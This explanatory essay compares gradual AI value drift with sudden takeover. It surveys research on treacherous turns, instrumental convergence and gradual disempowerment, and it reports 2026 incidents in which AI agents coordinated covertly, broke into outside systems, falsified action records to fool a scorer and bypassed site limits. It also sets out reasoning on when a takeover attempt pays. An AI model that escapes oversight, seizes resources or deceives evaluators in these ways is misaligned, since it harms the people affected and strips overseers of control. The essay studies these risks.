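# Gradual value drift and sudden takeover: two ways AI could escape human control

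## What separates gradual value drift from a sudden takeover?

AI researchers use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is and what it would look like. Two invented cases show how different it could look.

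In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems rapidly and deliberately seize decisive power. Suppose a company runs a very capable AI system on its own servers and lets it write code and manage other machines. Over a few days, the system copies itself to computers outside the company, disables the software that monitors it, and takes control of so much infrastructure that nobody can safely switch it off. It had behaved well in every earlier test because good behaviour was the way to get deployed.

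Now suppose that another company releases a new model every few months, and that each model helps to grade the training answers of the next. Each is slightly more inclined than the last to agree with its users, but every release passes its tests. The fifteenth model routinely gives advice that the company's staff would have rejected if they had compared it with the first model's, yet no model has disobeyed anyone. This is value drift, in which changes over many updates or much experience add up to move what an AI system favours or does away from what its developers and users intended. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match those intentions, so value drift is a gradual loss of alignment.

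### Speed, intent, notice and reversal

Gradual value drift and sudden takeover differ in how quickly people lose control, whether any AI intends to take it, whether anyone notices, and whether people can get it back. A scenario can resemble gradual drift in some of these ways and sudden takeover in others.

Of the differences between gradual drift and sudden takeover, speed and intent are the easiest to separate from each other. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, lists the speed of a loss of control separately from whether an AI system actively undermines control, and says the loss could be instantaneous or take years. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction between "decisive" risks, which strike abruptly, and "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller disruptions.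 Control can also be lost quickly without any AI system intending it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes AI agents that compete automatically for resources and drain an energy supply or a market's liquidity before people can step in. A system that did want power might well gather it over years if that were safer.

Intent is harder to pin down, because either the humans or the AI could have it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) studies what it calls unintentional loss of control, and a footnote explains that this means the humans did not intend it, whatever the AI was pursuing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also cause loss of control on purpose, by releasing highly autonomous systems. In a sudden takeover, the AI's intent is what matters,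 and identifying it requires no theory of machine consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and leaves aside whether the system experiences anything. Similarly, one can call a seizure of power deliberate if the system's behaviour is organised around getting power and adapts to obstacles.

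The same report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. Value drift fits neither label very well. The fifteenth model in the example does nothing to undermine its overseers, and they are still checking it, but with tools that no longer detect the fault.

Either path can escape notice, for different reasons. A system that plans a takeover has to hide the plan until it can act, when the takeover becomes obvious. Drift involves no concealment, but developers can miss it because they tend to compare each new model with the one before it. If a company accepts any release that scores at most one point below its predecessor, the score can fall fourteen points between the first model and the fifteenth without a single failed test. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit,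 Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether people would notice a slow erosion of their influence over society and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", but their reason is more about stopping the erosion than noticing it. They argue that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others, so that a defence built in politics, for example, gives way to pressure from the economy.

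Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether a reversible loss counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no mention of permanence. The 2025 wording of the *International AI Safety Report* also required that there be no clear path to regaining control. When a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, the incident met the EU definition but not the other.

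Stix and colleagues propose sorting loss of control into three degrees, based on severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harmful but easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging but can be contained with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The scheme is sensible, but it rests on little evidence about slow processes. The researchers drew 40 scenarios from 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They then used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a harm that is mild but very hard to stop, as early value drift would be. They also excluded gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain.

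According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, people would find it much harder to recover from an AI that fights their attempts to correct it than from one that is only erratic. This is a reason to expect a sudden takeover to be worse than gradual drift, and it seems right for a single system. Developers can retrain a drifted model that does not resist, or go back to an older copy, as long as someone sees that it needs correcting and still has a sound standard to retrain it towards. But resistance by an AI is only one obstacle to recovery. Kulveit and colleagues expect an effectively irreversible loss of control even without a coordinated bid for power, because people would no longer have much of the leverage over the economy and the state that they would need to reverse it.

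### Three things that can move

Talk of gradual loss often slides between the model's values, the human standard by which people judge the model, and people's influence over institutions.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's values change during training. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, to models at many points in training and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then judged how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Averaging these judgements gives a probability for each stance on a topic, and the drift is the change in those probabilities between two points in training. Training a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training it on a different dataset raised that probability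 by only 0.01, but raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" more broadly than the sense defined above, to mean any shift in expressed values during training, whether or not anyone wanted it. The large shift towards neutrality also came early, within about the first tenth of the training steps. The experiment therefore shows that a model's expressed values can change and that the change can be measured, but it is not evidence that changes accumulate slowly from one model to the next.

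The human reference, meaning the human judgements, data or behaviour against which developers train or check a system, can also change. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how people's thinking and habits may shift over repeated use of AI. Its example is a person who begins by exploring arguments with a chatbot and ends by sharing AI-supported political claims in public without checking them. If the people who rate a model's answers change in this way, their ratings will improve even if the model doesn't change. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a reference that never changed would be a poor one. But developers can't tell from a rising approval rate whether the model has improved or the raters have become easier to sway.

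People's influence over institutions is a separate question. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. The loss can also be partial, or limited to one level or one group. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if each AI system did what its designers intended. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

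What follows is mainly about the model's values. The human standard also matters, because people need a steady standard to tell how far a model has drifted, and so does influence over institutions, because someone has to be able to act on any drift they find.

### Decoupling from the human reference

The most worrying kind of drift is one that the developer's own measurements miss. Researchers who worry about this drift, called decoupling from the human reference, describe a system that keeps scoring well on those measurements while the measurements track human judgement less and less.

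Developers often train AI models using scores from a reward model, which has learned from human or AI preferences how to rate responses. Suppose a new reward model picks the same answer as human raters in nine comparisons out of ten, and the developers train several generations of models to score highly on it. The latest generation writes answers unlike any the raters saw, and the reward model agrees with people on only six in ten comparisons of these answers. The average score has risen the whole time, so the developers' charts show nothing wrong, and the developers would discover the problem only by asking people to compare the new answers.

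Value drift can happen without decoupling, since a model can drift in plain view, with falling scores, if its developer releases it anyway. Training on AI output doesn't always cut the tie to people either, provided fresh human judgement keeps coming in. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores its own or another model's outputs, stays tied to people as long as they keep checking its verdicts against their own and correcting it. In a small example from *Value Drifts*, two of the researchers checked 100 of the GPT-4o judge's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) argues that without enough human data, repeated training on AI-generated text makes a model's behaviour diverge from people's.

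### Where human judgement enters training

Developers build a model in overlapping stages that they often repeat. Every stage involves human judgement, some of which AI output can replace.

| Stage | What happens | Where human judgement enters | What AI output can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data | People wrote most of the text, and developers decide what to filter out | Some of the text |
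| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The model trains further on example prompts and responses | People write or select the examples | The responses, and sometimes the prompts |
| Preference training | The model learns to give the kind of response that raters prefer | People compare responses | The comparisons, through an AI judge |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model earns reward for answers that a program can check, as in maths or code | People choose the tasks and write the checks | The tasks, and some of the checks |
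| Updates after release | Developers fine-tune again and connect new tools or data | Users give feedback, and staff review failures | Some of the new examples and reviews |

Developers already routinely train AI models on text written by other models. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training sources of Claude Sonnet 5.5, alongside public information from the internet. Both fine-tuning sets in *Value Drifts* contain AI-written answers. WildChat consists of real conversations in which people wrote the prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, while Alpaca is entirely synthetic. Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat-trained models became so neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral, refusal-like answers. If they are right, one model's habits passed into others through the training data without anyone choosing them.

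Preference training has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on comparisons between responses, then train the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an AI judge makes comparisons easy to scale up but may pass on its own biases. It also describes a usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty that keeps the model close to a "reference model", which is typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning and is distinct from the human reference. The penalty limits how far one round of training can move the model. But production systems go through many rounds, and if developers measure closeness from a new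 starting point each time, the penalty does not limit the total change.

Anthropic has gone further in moving human judgement away from individual answers. It has written a long "constitution" that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. Much of people's influence now comes through a text that a model interprets, so people have to keep checking whether the rankings match what the document's writers meant.

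Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends least on personal taste, because the answer to a sum is right or wrong no matter who checks it. For the same reason, it offers little guidance on tact or on when to tell a user something unwelcome.

Developers can update a model after release without repeating pre-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capabilities can accumulate over successive updates. Faults can accumulate too, because each update builds on the last. Behaviour can also change without retraining. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents whose behaviour shifts as they work together over long periods, even though the models' weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. The paper attributes the shift to the agents' context, including a shared memory that feeds their earlier behaviour back to them.

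## Why do some researchers expect a sudden takeover?

Researchers who expect a sudden takeover argue that training gives an AI system goals that nobody intended, and that power and freedom from correction would help it reach most of those goals. In their view, a system capable enough to recognize this behaves well while it is weak, then tries to take control once it expects to succeed. A reader can accept the early steps of this argument and still reject the later ones.

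### From unintended goals to a treacherous turn

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well, not by writing goals into it, and more than one goal can produce the same scores. For example, a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests could learn to aim for programs that work, or only for passing the tests. While the agent has no way to cheat, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so training cannot favour one over the other. The behaviour differs once the agent can edit the tests, because an agent that aims only to pass them has a reason to change them.

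Some researchers worry that an AI with an unintended goal could seek power even if the goal is not dangerous in itself, because power is useful for almost anything. More computers would help an AI prove theorems or make money. It would fail at either goal if somebody switched it off or retrained it to pursue something else, so it has a reason to avoid correction even if it places no value on survival. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It is a claim about what would help an AI, which is weaker than a claim about what the AI will do. An AI that is only trying to finish today's translation gains almost nothing from controlling a power grid, and one that cares about how it acts may turn down power that would have been useful.

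In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added an argument about timing, which he called the "treacherous turn". An AI that wants power but would lose an open conflict does best by cooperating until it can win, because cooperation leads people to trust it and release it. Bostrom imagines a period of years in which smarter systems keep proving safer. Better driverless cars crash less, for example, and developers come to treat intelligence as a source of safety. They then test a much more capable AI in a closed environment, and it behaves perfectly. But past some level of ability, a system with bad goals also understands that it should behave perfectly, so the test can't show that it is safe, and the developers' past experience makes them more likely to trust it.

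Bostrom also described a turn that involves no deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will be helpful as long as that is its only method. If it becomes able to stimulate the sponsor's brain directly, it may do that instead, even though its goal has not changed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI's current argument, in *The Problem* (2024), is that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

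The case for a sudden takeover depends largely on how fast AI passes through the range of human ability, because rapid progress would leave little time to study systems that are almost able to take over. MIRI points to the board game Go, where AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. It also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. But Go is a poor guide to the speed of a takeover. Its rules are fixed and a program can practise it millions of times, while no system can rehearse taking over a real society.

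### Why the break would be abrupt

Steady growth in an AI's ability could lead to a sudden change in its behaviour. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 40, and a failed takeover at 0 because its developers would shut it down. An attempt is then worth making only if the chance of success is above 40%. That chance could rise from 5% to 39% over several years without changing what the AI does. In general, if *T* is the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *C* the value of cooperating, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success exceeds (*C* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

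The same formula shows what might prevent an attempt. If cooperation were worth 95 to the AI, it would have to be 95% sure of winning before trying. Good security lowers the chance of success. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with a successor that has different goals gets less from cooperating, so it might attempt a takeover even with a low chance of success. Real systems may not calculate this accurately. One that misjudged its chances could try too early and fail, which would give people a warning they would not expect from the pure form of the argument.

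A person can expect AI to improve gradually and still fear a sudden takeover. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast as they can, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*. These are one expert's judgements, and his estimate of the odds is not based on a measurement.

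The treacherous turn also makes good behaviour weak evidence of safety. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would seize power if it could, and that a safe model passes the evaluator's test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model fails to hide its aims and passes only half the time, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 11%. If the unsafe model hides its aims and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%. Further tests add little evidence if the model can pass them all by hiding its aims in the same way.

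If years of good behaviour would barely count against the argument, they can't support it either, so its supporters need some other reason to think that a hidden danger exists. They could look for one in systems that have already misbehaved.

### Selsam's two premises

OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam published a much shorter version of the argument, *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), on 14 September 2026, as Wright (2026) reported in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*. Selsam's first premise, which is empirical, is that models, and groups of models, develop unintended goals through training and often do extreme things to achieve them. His second, which is logical, is that being able to overpower humanity would give them many new and undesirable ways to achieve those goals. He concludes that if a powerful model ever realises that humans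 no longer constrain it, people should not be at all confident that it will stay within the bounds they intended.

That conclusion follows, but elsewhere in the statement Selsam makes the stronger claim that such models would "probably do something extreme and destroy humanity". The two premises don't establish that this is probable. To establish that, Selsam would also have to show that the extreme options serve most unintended goals better than the mild ones do, and that nothing else in the model's motives rules them out. Selsam guesses that, because developers build these models to solve very hard problems and run huge engineering projects, an unconstrained one might industrialise the planet until humans could not live on it.

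The logical premise is close to Bostrom's case of the happy sponsor. It requires only that the model gain a new option and have a goal that favours taking it. The model need not have been planning this since training, though Selsam also expects concealment, with models increasingly seeming aligned in tests even when they are not.

Selsam also partly answers the objection about Go, arguing that AI research is itself largely a game of improving a few chosen measurements and that models are getting better at helping with it. AI systems could therefore improve very quickly even if the wider world is nothing like a board game. Selsam concedes that today's models need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially once training ends, and that slow steps remain, such as waiting for large experiments to finish. The statement makes fast progress plausible but doesn't show that any system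 could soon overpower humanity.

### What groups of agents did in 2026

Selsam's main evidence for the empirical premise is a series of incidents in which groups of AI agents broke rules together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent had to break into test software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But many found a way to leave messages for each other, reached the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

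OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found other ways to produce the hidden text, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method, and they hoped to learn about that scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each.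 It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Some agents also risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early to do so. Selsam considers this behavior the important part, arguing that even someone who knew every mistake OpenAI had made would not have predicted it, because the agents had picked up odd tendencies that were merely correlated with reward in training. Better rewards might prevent a similar attack, but developers would still not get exactly what they train for.

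The records support this only in part. OpenAI believes that the forbidden communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate, and its monitoring showed the communication becoming more common over one training run. That is an unintended tendency produced by training, which fits the empirical premise. But the sacrifices were often small, because several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing.

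The incident also bears on the claim that power is useful for most goals, because it is a small, real case of agents seeking power as a means. Some agents stopped doing anything that would help with their own task and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later.

The break-in at Hugging Face provides almost no support for the claim that a capable system behaves well while it is weak. OpenAI's agents had been breaking the rules in training since May, and they wrote out their reasoning in plain words. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, but wherever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if anyone had switched it on for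 these tests. Believers in the treacherous turn can reply that careless systems are the ones people catch. That may be true, but it means the agents at Hugging Face are not examples of careful systems.

Other incidents in 2026 were smaller. In September, OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. However, Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of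 Claude rather than a group, and that Claude kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop it, and never tried to hide what it had done.

Claude Mythos 5 also took actions outside the scope of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. It did so in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

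Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes behaviour that the company judged significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world impact. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. These cases suggest an agent that persists with its task when it should stop, but none shows an agent gathering power to use against its developers.

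### A failure to question the task

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the popular picture of a rogue AI contradicts itself. It imagines an AI intelligent enough to cope with anything in the real world, yet unable to notice that a command, taken literally, has become absurd. A truly general intelligence would stop and ask what the command was for. Language models, in their view, are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their context has started and cannot judge whether it still makes sense. On this account, the break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of AI's generality rather than a rebellion.

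This account describes several of the incidents well. Claude continued its exercise after there were signs that the targets were real, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. It fits other parts of the record badly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway, so noticing the problem rarely changed what they did. A few agents did refuse, and one called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical". Archer and Suhendra could answer that a refusal is just another plot that a model has learned to extend, but then no incident could show that they were wrong, because any behaviour would count as extending a plot.

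The alleged contradiction also has a gap, because understanding that people did not mean a command literally is different from caring what they meant. A con artist, for example, understands the victim's wishes very well. An AI could be general enough to see that its developers would object, and go ahead anyway because its goal does not include their approval.

If Archer and Suhendra are right about today's models, there is reason to doubt that current systems are secretly biding their time. But a system could still be dangerous without rebelling if it pursues a bad plan without questioning it and can break into other people's computers. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks, and Bostrom's case of the happy sponsor doesn't involve rebellion either.

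### Strange motives and safe behaviour

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts more of the argument and rejects a different step. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will leave AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn reward, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system. Carlsmith agrees that this would be a serious problem for an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, since even small flaws in its goals could be disastrous. But he argues that developers don't need to build an AI like that, only one that follows instructions safely.

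For that purpose, the motives that matter most are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. They apply to actions themselves, just as an honest person does not need to work out the long-term consequences before refusing to steal. These motives can be quite unlike a human's, as long as they make the AI behave safely in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image models, which classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways. Carefully altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool these models, but the models can still be reliable enough for practical use.

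An AI with such motives would not make the comparison described above. It would refuse to attempt a takeover even if it expected to succeed. Such motives would therefore keep unintended goals from leading to a bid for power, without requiring developers to give the AI exactly the right values.

The July incident is a hard test for this idea. One agent recognised that its instructions did not authorise harm to Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which was enough to make the first one continue. On the other hand, OpenAI later found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software setup. Carlsmith's approach relies on the fact that the same underlying model can be far safer in some situations than in others, so developers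 have to know in advance which situations their systems will face.

Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might still go rogue, by taking the nearest route to them that its other motives do not rule out. It might also fake its good motives, or have sincere ones that fail in a new situation, where the first failure could be decisive. Strange motives make these problems worse because it is harder to predict how they will apply. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later ones safe, and considers it extremely dangerous to trust that an AI smarter than humans, with alien drives, will turn down power. The treacherous turn therefore remains possible on Carlsmith's account. An AI that only pretends to reject rogue options would pass the same tests as one that truly rejects them, and its developers might not learn which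 they had built until it had a real chance of taking over.

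## How could people lose control without any AI revolt?

A treacherous turn requires an AI that seeks power and waits for an opportunity to take it. Other researchers expect people to lose control through AI systems that mostly do the jobs they were built for, in a society that adapts badly to them. Since 2019, they have made three main versions of this argument, each with a different cause for the loss of control. A city police force that hands more and more of its work to AI can show how they differ.

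### Aiming at what can be measured

Before his 2026 warning about loss of control, Paul Christiano expected a slower failure. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, he doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators. He described two other failures, a slow slide ("going out with a whimper") and a sudden breakdown ("going out with a bang").

People could begin to lose control because trial and error works only on goals that somebody can measure fairly soon. A campaign can test a hundred messages on voters and keep the ones that win votes. It can't use this method to find messages that help voters decide whether the candidate would bring about the society they want, because no quick result shows which messages helped. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure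 and progress on goals that are not.

Law enforcement is one of his examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so police receive 600 reports. A patrol scheme that prevents 100 burglaries would reduce reports to 540. A longer reporting form that discourages some victims, so that only half of burglaries are reported, would reduce reports to 500 without preventing any burglaries. An AI system that tries thousands of small changes and keeps whatever lowers the number of reports will choose the longer form, even if it has no intention to deceive anyone.

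For a while, people would catch such problems. The city could survey residents instead of counting reports, and Christiano expects such fixes to work at first. But as AI systems become too complicated for people to follow, people also have to fix the measures by trial and error, using another measure to judge the results. Eventually the police keep residents feeling safe by hiding police failures, while other AI systems similarly manipulate customers, investors and voters. People may never agree on when things went wrong, since many of them really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

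The first half of this argument is easy to accept, because organisations were gaming their own targets long before AI. The claim that people would become unable to repair the measures is more doubtful. AI could help them design better ones, and language models can already discuss what a police force is for. But developers train these models partly on people's ratings, which are also a measure, so the models' help could have the same fault.

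Christiano's breakdown has a different cause. Training searches through a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of these may be aimed at gaining influence, and they would score well too, because a system has to score well to be deployed. Christiano did not claim to know how common they would be. Influence is useful for many different goals, which suggests that they could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to pursue influence well.

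A police system of this kind would work well for years, then start seizing resources and defending itself when somebody tried to shut it down. Christiano thought an unrecoverable breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and set off failures in others, and people would depend on them too heavily to recover. This is closer to a takeover than the slide is, although it doesn't require a single dominant AI or a common plan. In the slide, the police system keeps pursuing the target its developers gave it, whereas in the breakdown it had pursued that target all along only to gain influence. Christiano admitted that the two can't be clearly separated in practice.

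### Harms that wear a society down

Kasirzadeh focuses less on AI systems' goals than on how much disruption a society can absorb. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, one superintelligent AI system, whose effects spread everywhere, causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society. These smaller disruptions build up, amplify one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

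Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals launch attacks through household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Disinformation has already destroyed the trust governments need to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

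A city's police force might use AI to watch the streets more closely. Residents who resent the surveillance might then stop cooperating, and the police might respond with more of it. Kasirzadeh describes this loop for governments in general. Faked recordings also make evidence harder to trust. These are local problems, and none of them threatens humanity by itself.

In her account, such problems become catastrophic past a critical threshold, where a small shock has a large effect. Suppose the force has 1,000 officers who can work without its AI dispatch system, and it needs 600 of them to keep order when the system fails. If it loses 50 a year, it can get through an outage at any time in the next eight years. After nine years it has only 550, and the same kind of outage leaves parts of the city without police. No single year's cut is unusual, and earlier outages give no warning because the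 force still has enough officers to handle them.

Much of the harm in the scenario comes from criminals, governments and companies that use AI for their own ends, and the AI systems could all be doing what their users want. This makes the early steps easier to believe than a treacherous turn, but the last step, a collapse that nobody can reverse, is harder to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. The pandemic does show that disruption spreads quickly, but most of the systems it disrupted recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be irreversible.

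She also considers the objection that the model is too complicated to predict anything. She replies that people can use it to decide what to monitor, and she proposes a network of watchdogs for different sectors that share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. The proposal is sensible, but she leaves the thresholds to be worked out elsewhere. Until someone does that, the watchdogs could see harms accumulating without knowing how many more a society can take.

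### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not always justly. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, which gives people leverage even when they don't try to use it. An employer has to keep its staff willing to work, and a government needs people who are productive enough to pay taxes. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need.

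A city needs people to staff and fund its police, which gives them leverage. An unlawful order has to pass through many officers, who can refuse it, leak it or resign, and the city pays for the force with taxes on people who work there. If AI systems do the policing and companies run by AI pay most of the taxes, the city loses much less by ignoring its residents. The police could then stop serving residents without anyone deciding that they should. States funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't depend on its people's taxes has less reason to listen to them.

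A similar change happens in culture. An ideology that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves used to die out with them. Once AI can do the work and also produce and spread the ideas, an ideology can flourish without benefiting people.

Changes in the economy, culture and the state then reinforce one another. Companies lobby for laws that favour the AI they profit from, and politicians who rely on AI for advice and drafting find those laws reasonable. People who spend their days with AI assistants and companions come to see human decisions as slow and unreliable, so they object less when the police force or a ministry replaces its staff with AI.

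*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, reduces this argument to a short chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs to it, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This omits an important part of the original argument. A generous income for everyone would let people survive, but they would still depend on the government to keep paying it, and the government would have little need of them.

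### Persuasion in the open

An AI system could also change a culture openly and on purpose. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace (2024) gives the deliberately silly example of an AI that wants things near the letter X to have red vertical stripes. It could conceal this preference for years in the hope of taking over the world. But it could also design an attractive striped logo, invent some slang or, if it talks to billions of people every day, imply that admired people share its taste.

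Grace guesses that an AI at least as powerful as she is, but not powerful enough to take over the world, would do better to persuade people openly. People's deeper values may be fairly stable, but what they want from day to day changes a lot. She also sees no reason to treat total control as special, since taking over 1% of the world might secure about 1% of the future.

Persuasion affects the calculation behind a treacherous turn. In the earlier example, an attempt made sense above a 40% chance of success. If persuasion raises the value of cooperating from 40 to 60, an attempt makes sense only above a 60% chance. The AI then has less reason to scheme, and people can see what it is doing. However, they may face powerful attempts to change their values long before any AI could seize power.

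Grace says she has not worked this idea through, and she doubts that it would always be bad. If people enjoy using the striped logo, both they and the AI benefit. The harm depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that wanted people to spend all their time painting stripes would harm them far more. Persuasion also changes the human standard used to judge AI systems, since residents who have adopted the police system's idea of safety will rate the police highly.

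### Would people notice and stop it?

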